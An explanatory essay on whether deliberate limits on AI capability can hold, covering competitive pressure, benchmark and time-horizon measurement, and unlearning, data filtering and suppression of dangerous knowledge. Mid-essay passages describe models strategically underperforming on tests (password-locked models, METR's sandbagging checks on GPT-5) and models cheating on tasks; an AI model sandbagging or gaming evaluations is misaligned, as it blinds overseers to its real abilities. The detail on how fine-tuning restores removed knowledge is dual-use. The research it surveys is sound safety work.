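# Can a Deliberately Chosen Limit on AI Capability Hold Under Competition?

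## What a capability ceiling is, and what it means for one to be stable

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that the people who build or govern artificial intelligence decide not to exceed, although they could. A company might hold its models below the point where they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Two governments might agree that nobody in either country will build an AI that can carry out AI research without human help. Most proposals for a ceiling come from people who worry that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist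 of OpenAI, two companies that compete to build the most capable models.

They turned to a government because, as they put it, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Any ceiling faces the same difficulty, because holding to it means not building something valuable while a rival may be building it.

### How a model comes by its abilities

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text and can use that skill to operate other software. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the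 weights slightly to make the prediction better. The model acquires knowledge of chemistry, for example, without anyone programming it in, because that knowledge helps it predict texts about chemistry. The knowledge is spread across the weights, so developers can't remove it by deleting a file.

Developers then train the model further, on much less material, to make it a useful assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They later simulated an attack by fine-tuning those models on a subject they had withheld, using about 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth as much, and some 17 hours on two chips.

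Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. The weights stay fixed during inference. The output depends on both the weights and the context, which is the text given to the model, such as the user's question, an attached document, or the results of a web search. A model can therefore use a fact that isn't stored in its weights.

Many leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or control how others modify them.

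### What counts as a ceiling

Progress might level off on its own because money, chips or ideas run short. Nobody would have chosen that slowdown, so there would be no commitment to break, and it would be poor evidence about whether a chosen limit can hold. A pause stops further development, usually for a time. A ceiling permits more, since developers may keep making systems below it cheaper, more reliable and better tested.

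Pacing is harder to distinguish from a ceiling because it can also involve a cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. One of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training about nine months earlier. On any given day, this rule caps the capability of the models they can use for research. But the cap rises as newer models pass the nine-month mark, so the rule fixes a delay, whereas a ceiling stays at the same level until the parties decide to move it. A plateau is the period during which a ceiling holds and the most capable systems stay at about the same level. *AI 2040: Plan A*, an international plan from the same group, proposes one.

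Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" for all measures of this kind. He favors standards that apply again at each new level of development, with a real way to meet them, and warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes. Under such standards, a ceiling is one stage in a series, and its design includes the condition for going above it.

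A refusal differs from a capability ceiling in that the model can do the task but declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without any safeguards, in a test of how well the model could run an influence campaign. Removing the safeguards would not give the model an ability it lacked.

Ceilings also differ in what they limit. Some limit the inputs to training, most often the amount of computation, on the assumption that less computation produces a less capable model. A developer can instead limit what the weights contain, by leaving a subject out of the training data or by altering the finished model so that it loses a skill. The limit can also come from the system's design. A system that does little besides predict the shapes of proteins will not plan a cyberattack, however good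 its predictions become. Finally, a developer can build the full capability and restrict who may use it. This last kind doesn't quite fit the definition, because the developer has already exceeded the level it withholds from everyone else, but it is included here because much of what companies call limits takes this form.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a ceiling stable can mean that the limited system stays limited when others alter it. That depends on what an outsider can do with the weights, some data and some chips. Protections for open-weight models have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that attackers could consistently undo the protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates of the weights) or fewer.

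The claim may instead be that the parties keep to the limit. It fails if a party defects, meaning that it decides to exceed the ceiling, openly or in secret. A company that limits itself alone has nobody else to monitor, but it does not gain much time. Carlsmith calls the usual version "burning a lead". The company slows down for as long as its head start lasts, which may not be long if everyone else is racing. If it keeps holding back after that, it falls behind, and the companies still racing continue to pose the risk it wanted to avoid.

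Stability also depends on whether the limit keeps the same effect as methods improve. The typical failure is erosion, in which the ceiling gradually loses its effect without anyone openly breaking it. For example, a fixed cap on training computation allows increasingly capable models as training methods become more efficient. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continues, a fixed amount of computation will achieve after *t* months what would have taken 2^(*t*/8) times as much at the start. Over two years the factor is 8, or between about 3 and 28 using the ends of the confidence interval.

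A ceiling can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that all developers agree to remove weapons-related biology from their open-weight models, and all comply, but they use a technique that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo. Anyone who downloads a model can then restore the knowledge. Now suppose that one developer builds a model with so little knowledge of the subject that no affordable amount of fine-tuning helps, while a rival trains on everything. The first developer's system is stable, but the agreement has collapsed. The computation cap fails in a third way, because inspectors could confirm every month that all parties were complying while the cap gradually lost its effect.

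### Two hard cases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In most applications, the safeguards work partly by sending questions flagged as concerning cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on one set of scientific tasks of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos, and the company attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

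Anthropic limits access to Fable's capabilities in two fields but puts no ceiling on the model's weights. The weights contain everything that Mythos can do, so anyone who stole them would have Mythos. The limit holds as long as Anthropic keeps the weights secure and users fail to trick the safeguards. Anthropic can also revise the limit on its own. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and gave access to only a handful of organisations, then released a guarded public version less than three months later. The company had developed safeguards and changed its mind about what they allowed; nobody had defected, and the limit had not eroded. The limit also does not reduce general ability. On one of the coding tests that Anthropic reports, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1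 per cent, while its predecessor, ten weeks older, scored 32.4.

In the other case, which is almost the reverse, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The gap in the models' knowledge persisted through as many as 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the context, the filtered models used it and did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine may find such a passage by itself.

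Whether that model is below the ceiling depends on whether the ceiling applies to the weights alone or to the system a user deals with, which is the weights plus search. The weights still lack the dangerous knowledge, but the system does not, or at least not reliably. O'Brien and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous material, a person could have used the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for a small model that mostly repeats what it reads, but it is less convincing for a model that can combine twenty papers better than the person asking. They also think the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users a database of the missing material. This would turn a limit on what the weights contain into a limit on access.

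A ceiling is worth arguing about only if the people who set it specify what it limits. The same model can pass a rule about its weights and fail a rule about the complete system, including its tools.

### The argument that ceilings do not last

The main argument that a capability ceiling is unstable is that each party gains by exceeding it. More capability brings an advantage in profit, military strength or the speed of research, and the advantage is greatest while rivals stay below the limit. Those rivals cannot easily check whether a party has exceeded it. Meanwhile, methods improve and spread, so more parties can reach the forbidden level at lower cost. Eventually one of them exceeds the limit, and the others lose much of their reason for keeping to it.

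The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* can speak about advantage from direct experience, because the pressure they describe is on their own employers. But the premise also requires the advantage to outweigh whatever the party itself risks by going above the line, and someone who thinks the next generation of systems might escape all control has reason to doubt that it does.

Some limits on AI development are much easier to verify than others. Carlsmith points out that advanced chips depend on a handful of companies and that large data centres need a great deal of power and infrastructure, so one country has some hope of seeing what another has built. Research on better algorithms leaves no such evidence. He thinks a government could enforce a ban on this research at home fairly well, but that verifying a ban inside a rival state is much harder. Computation is therefore the easiest input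 to inspect, but a cap on it limits capability less as algorithms improve.

If a leading developer stops, and a rival with a fraction *s* of its computation keeps improving its algorithms at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the rival catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months. With a tenth of the computation, that takes about 27 months, and with a hundredth, about 53. Carlsmith gives roughly these figures but expects slower progress during a real pause, because fewer people would be working on capabilities and they would have less computation for experiments. AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

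The spread of models and algorithms between companies can also favour restraint. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. To the extent that followers advance by copying, a leader who stops also slows them. The calculation above assumes that the rival keeps improving at full speed on its own, so to that extent it underestimates how long the rival would take to catch up.

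Doubts about a ceiling can also matter before it exists, because, as Carlsmith observes, the people who would have to set up a regime are less likely to try if they can foresee that it will fail.

None of the premises includes a time frame, but whether a ceiling can hold depends a good deal on how long it must last. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of nations, using limits on computation designed to tighten as algorithms improve, could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He thinks the difficulty of policing algorithmic research may make pauses lasting decades unworkable.

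## Measuring whether a system is below the line

Parties can keep to a ceiling only if they can tell which models are above it. If the ceiling is stated as a capability, they can't be sure until someone has trained the model. Developers do make forecasts: they train a series of small models, see how the error in predicting text falls as computation grows, and extrapolate to a large one. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, that error means nothing by itself about what a model can do. The extrapolation also assumes fixed training methods and data quality, and both are improving quickly. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

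For the most dangerous systems, finding out that one is above the line after it has been built may be too late. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once such a model exists, a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Testing a finished model is also better at showing what it can do than what it can't. If a model completes a task without cheating or luck, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, but enforcing a limit requires an upper bound.

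### Two yardsticks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Benchmarks stop separating models once all the new ones score near 100 per cent, and different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would say little. Epoch borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model with capability *C* will on average score

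1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α, and it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The units are arbitrary: Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

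Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the formula, a five-point gain would take a model from 50 to about 74 per cent on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to about 60 per cent on one like WeirdML. Smaller differences are hard to establish. Epoch gives a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so a regulator who drew a line between those two would have more than a one-in-four chance of putting them in the wrong order.

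METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows:

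1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the horizon and β determines how sharply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour cap on the horizon would therefore admit a model that completes some tasks of about that length every time.

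*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year.

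### Why measurement is getting harder

METR had been running out of tasks that the best models fail. Its previous suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that people had been timed on only 5 of those 31. As a result, the estimates for strong models became imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

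The new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to bound them will double in length, and presumably in cost, at the same rate.

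Scoring is also difficult, because a program can check whether code runs but can't easily check whether a research idea is any good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say much about how fast models will close the remaining gap.

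Some of these problems matter more for a ceiling than for a forecast, because enforcing a ceiling requires knowing a system's actual level, not just the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

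Tests can also make models look better than they are at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are a good reason not to equate a horizon of a work week with a week of an employee's work, and a ceiling set by such scores might stop models that are much less useful than they look. The results are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can check immediately whether an attempt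 worked, much as METR's scoring programs do.

### Equal scores, different abilities

Suppose two models get the same scores on every benchmark except one in programming and one in virology. The first model scores 80 per cent in programming and 40 per cent in virology, and the second scores the reverse. If those two benchmarks have the same difficulty, slope and noise, both models get the same ECI, because swapping the two scores does not change the calculation. On the virology test alone, the second model would be about 9 points ahead on the ECI scale if the test were as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 22 if it were as shallow as WeirdML. Either gap is larger than the five points between the last two records. If a ceiling meant to keep beginners from making biological weapons relied on the ECI, the same ceiling would apply to both models despite their different virology scores.

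The example is invented, but real progress is uneven too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* measures four capabilities instead of one, partly because some tests that people find trivial are hard for models. If the ceiling covers one dangerous skill, the obvious remedy is to test that skill directly. A general index makes more sense when the concern is broad, as with models that could take over AI research, but it can still miss a model that is strong in exactly the skills that research needs.

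A point or a doubling also doesn't mean the same amount of progress everywhere on these scales. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

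### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to ability before moving to the main set. It then looks for runs in which the model cheated or reached its token limit. These choices affect the result. When METR ran the same tasks on two evaluation systems, the estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes on the first and 164 on the second, while that of OpenAI's o3 was 94 on the first and 78 on the second. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, but in a closer comparison o3 scored significantly better on the first system. METR suspects that the prompts and tools there suited o3.

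Developers currently benefit from high scores, so they have every reason to draw out a model's full capability. Under a ceiling, a developer whose model is near the line would benefit from a low score. It could test lazily, which would be hard to distinguish from trying and failing to draw out that capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest private benchmarks, which would make it harder to train a model for the test, and outside evaluators with access to companies' internal models. The outside evaluators seem more important, because a private benchmark gives no protection if the company runs it badly.

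A model might also underperform strategically, for example because its training has given it goals that a low score would help it achieve. In 2024 researchers deliberately created a version of this by training "password-locked" models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. A little fine-tuning on good answers often recovered the hidden ability without the password. That was encouraging, but unlike these researchers, testers looking for an ability that no person has yet shown would have no good answers to train on and wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

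By 2025 METR was checking a commercial model, GPT-5, for underperformance before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning the model wrote during its tests. The review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. This kind of check can work on a model that nobody has deliberately locked, which the password experiments could not show. But it depends on the written reasoning being accurate and the company's answers being true, and METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

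### How far below the feared level

Since the score may be too low and the model may improve later, the line has to sit below the level that people actually fear. On a scale like the time horizon, where errors multiply, the calculation is

line = feared level / (test error × later improvement)

Suppose, for illustration, that the parties fear a model with a horizon of 100 hours. If they use ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for test error and assume that better tools and further training could double a finished model's horizon, they should set the line at 100 / (2.3 × 2), or about 22 hours.

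Developers would have to stop lower still, because they learn what a model can do only after training it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4. If the next model might make the same jump, developers should stop training stronger ones when their best model measures about 9 hours, and public models are already well past that. The whole margin below the line is then a factor of 11, or a little over a year of progress at the current rate.

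Multiplying the three factors assumes the worst case for all of them at once, and parties who accept some risk could choose a smaller margin. But the uncertainty for the strongest models can be much larger than a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was 5.5 times the central estimate. Better measurement would permit the parties to build more capable systems, which gives a developer a reason to help improve the tests even though it would prefer a low score on them.

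A large margin is also politically hard to defend, because critics can point to systems above the line that have done no great harm, and they may be right about each one. MIRI accepts this difficulty. It doesn't consider today's leading models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it proposes a limit on training computation far below what they used, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

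### Limiting capability or limiting a proxy

A proxy is something that tends to correlate with capability but is easier to observe, most often the computation used in training. Developers can estimate that computation before training starts, so they are unlikely to cross the line by accident. Outsiders can monitor the training chips without agreeing on what a test result means, and the model's behavior can't hide how much computation was used to train it.

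A limit on computation loosens as methods improve, and this may happen much faster than a halving every 8 months implies. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, a limit that was cautious in January would be nearly meaningless by December. A computation limit also catches harmless systems, so MIRI's draft agreement allows exemptions in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In principle, a limit on measured capability avoids both problems, because it doesn't loosen when methods improve or restrict a large but harmless model. In practice, it depends on all the tests described above and applies only once the model exists.

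The two kinds of limit fail at different points, so it makes sense to use both. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use a minimum share of their computation, perhaps 70 per cent, to run models for outside customers, and perhaps another 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave little for building stronger models. The government would meanwhile measure capabilities with something like the ECI and adjust the shares. Companies would follow day-to-day rules on computation, which auditors can check, and the capability tests would show whether those rules were strict enough.

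This seems a better use of capability tests than making them the only barrier, since a test that is wrong by a factor of two would lead to a badly chosen share rather than an immediate breach. But the government would still find out that the shares were too generous only by testing a model that someone had already trained, so it would also need to build a margin into the proxy.

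## Removing a capability from a model: unlearning, data filtering and suppression

A developer whose model tests above the line can withhold it, or can try to bring it below the line by removing the dangerous ability and keeping the rest. It can also stop the model from acquiring the ability during pretraining. Removal and prevention would both put the limit in the weights, so it would apply to anyone who downloads the model as well as to paying customers. How long the limit lasts after download depends on tamper resistance, the amount of fine-tuning a model withstands before a removed capability returns.

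### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and a test of whether unlearning works. RMU has become the usual baseline for later methods. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions leave out the most sensitive facts and cover related ones that a person building a weapon would probably also need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

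RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads. The model consists of a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones, and the last layer's output gives the prediction. RMU picks a layer partway through and fine-tunes the model on two sets of text. The forget set covers the subject to be removed, and the retain set contains material that the model should still handle normally. Training minimises the sum

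average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) is the activation at token *t* in the model being altered, and h₀(t) is the activation at the same token in a frozen copy of the original model. The squared double bars denote squared distance. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the program samples the elements of u uniformly between 0 and 1. The number c scales u to a chosen length.

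The first term is small only when every passage about the forbidden subject produces nearly the same meaningless activation, which the later layers can't turn into an answer. The second term penalises any change in how the model processes the retain set, and α sets the weight of that penalty. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses 7.5 for c and 1,200 for α, following earlier work. The whole procedure takes only 150 updates, so it needs far less compute than pretraining.

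Li, Pan and colleagues found that RMU greatly reduced scores on their benchmark while mostly preserving general ability. Neither hostile prompts nor simple classifiers trained to read answers off the activations recovered the knowledge. They mainly had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can reapply the method after a customer fine-tunes a model.

People who hold the weights can also fine-tune the model, which can restore what unlearning removed. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a model with 8 billion weights. Its score on a set of the cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6 per cent to 28.7, close to guessing, and further fine-tuning brought it back to 54.6. The researchers had divided the forbidden material into two parts chosen to overlap as little as possible, removed both, fine-tuned the model on one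 and tested it on the other. The model therefore recovered facts that the fine-tuning had not supplied, which suggests that they had remained in the weights. RMU also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 65.1 to 52.8 per cent.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions, and so does the fine-tuning that reverses it. In their approximation, the fraction of the change that *T* steps of fine-tuning undo along one direction is

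1 − e^(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *k* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. They therefore confined the unlearning to low-variance directions. Combined with two other recent techniques, this brought the cybersecurity score down to 25.9 per cent, and the same fine-tuning raised it only to 31.6. That is a large improvement, and it suggests that the poor record of unlearning is partly a fault of the early methods. But it is a result against one kind of attack, and RMU also looked robust when its inventors tested it.

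Most protections still fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, as the survey by O'Brien and colleagues showed, and the fine-tuning doesn't have to be hostile. When the team fine-tuned protected models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, rapidly stopped working. A company adapting a model to its own business could therefore restore a removed capability by accident, eroding the ceiling without anyone defecting.

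### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning fails because of what it trains a model to do or because of the old weights it starts from. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on an ordinary test even though one would learn a forbidden skill much faster.

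They also trained a model that started from random weights to imitate the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The old weights were evidently the problem. This suggested applying ordinary unlearning and then distilling the result, which means training a new model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new model copies the suppressed behaviour but does not inherit the hidden knowledge.

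Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model only partly before the distillation. They set the starting weights to

(1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random noise

The value *a* sets how much the model is damaged. At 0 nothing changes, and as *a* approaches 1 almost nothing of the old model remains. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computation. At the strongest setting, retraining the small models to regain the capability was as hard as teaching it to a model built from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Producing them took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to build such a model, and only 0.01 per cent of the training data had to be labelled.

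For a large model, 60 per cent of the training cost is still a lot of money. However, developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and they could apply unlearning first at little extra cost. The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On a commercial model with about 2 billion weights, the method made dangerous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

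### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biological threats and related science. In the first stage, a program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 91 per cent of the pretraining documents. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model they fine-tuned on about 198,000 documents to distinguish threat-related text from ordinary biology and everything else. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was threat-related, and the program discarded those above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

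In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every pretraining document that the keyword list caught, 8.42 per cent of the total. The last 50 billion training tokens contained more instructive and specialised text. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same amount. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

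Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On the biology part of Li, Pan and colleagues' benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. So O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance in it.

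The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the post-training methods did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the scarcer resource. The public benchmark and its documents, a fairly harmless stand-in, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for a lone beginner, but a state weapons programme already has the experts and the documents.

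Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge when it is in the context. The researchers showed this by writing 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and testing the models with and without the summaries. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models fail even with the summary, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

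A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire news story about a war, even if only two of its sentences are about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead trained a classifier to label single tokens. In one variant, the model reads the forbidden tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them. They tested models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, which are too small to show much dangerous ability, and used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject.

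The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical examinations, while its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a subject to recognise when to decline.

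Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from passages in its context. Labelling is also a difficulty, because their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to label its data. This may not matter for some time, since recognising a text about virology is much easier than doing virology.

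### Suppression during pretraining

A filtered model is ignorant of the subject, but it can be quick to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the learning itself harder. They also used medicine as the target. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones until 20 per cent of the tokens were gone. They pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

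ordinary: new weights = weights − η × gradient of the error on the retained text

suppression: new weights = weights + *c* × η × gradient of the error on the medical text

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. An ordinary step improves the model's predictions of the retained text, while a suppression step worsens its predictions of medical text. The factor *c* was 3 for the largest model. Applying suppression steps to a finished model tends to damage its general abilities, but here the ordinary steps in between keep rebuilding them.

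To measure tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They had pretrained the largest model, which has 1.03 billion weights, on 20.6 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight. The table gives their results for that size, with the fine-tuning also shown as a share of pretraining. The last two columns show how much higher the model's error was than the unfiltered model's on medical and biology questions before any fine-tuning.

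| Method | Fine-tuning tokens until medical text prediction recovered | Share of pretraining tokens | Rise in error, medicine | Rise in error, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 4.09 | 0.59 |

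Before fine-tuning, RMU looked like the most thorough removal, but reversing it took about a fourteenth as much text as reversing suppression. A model's performance just after a removal is evidently a poor guide to how long the removal will last. Suppression also harmed biology performance less than RMU or token filtering did. Rathi and Radford found a wider gap between token filtering and RMU, with the placeholder variant of filtering taking 13 times as much text to undo as RMU. In the DETER test, RMU was applied in addition to filtering, which may be why it did relatively better there.

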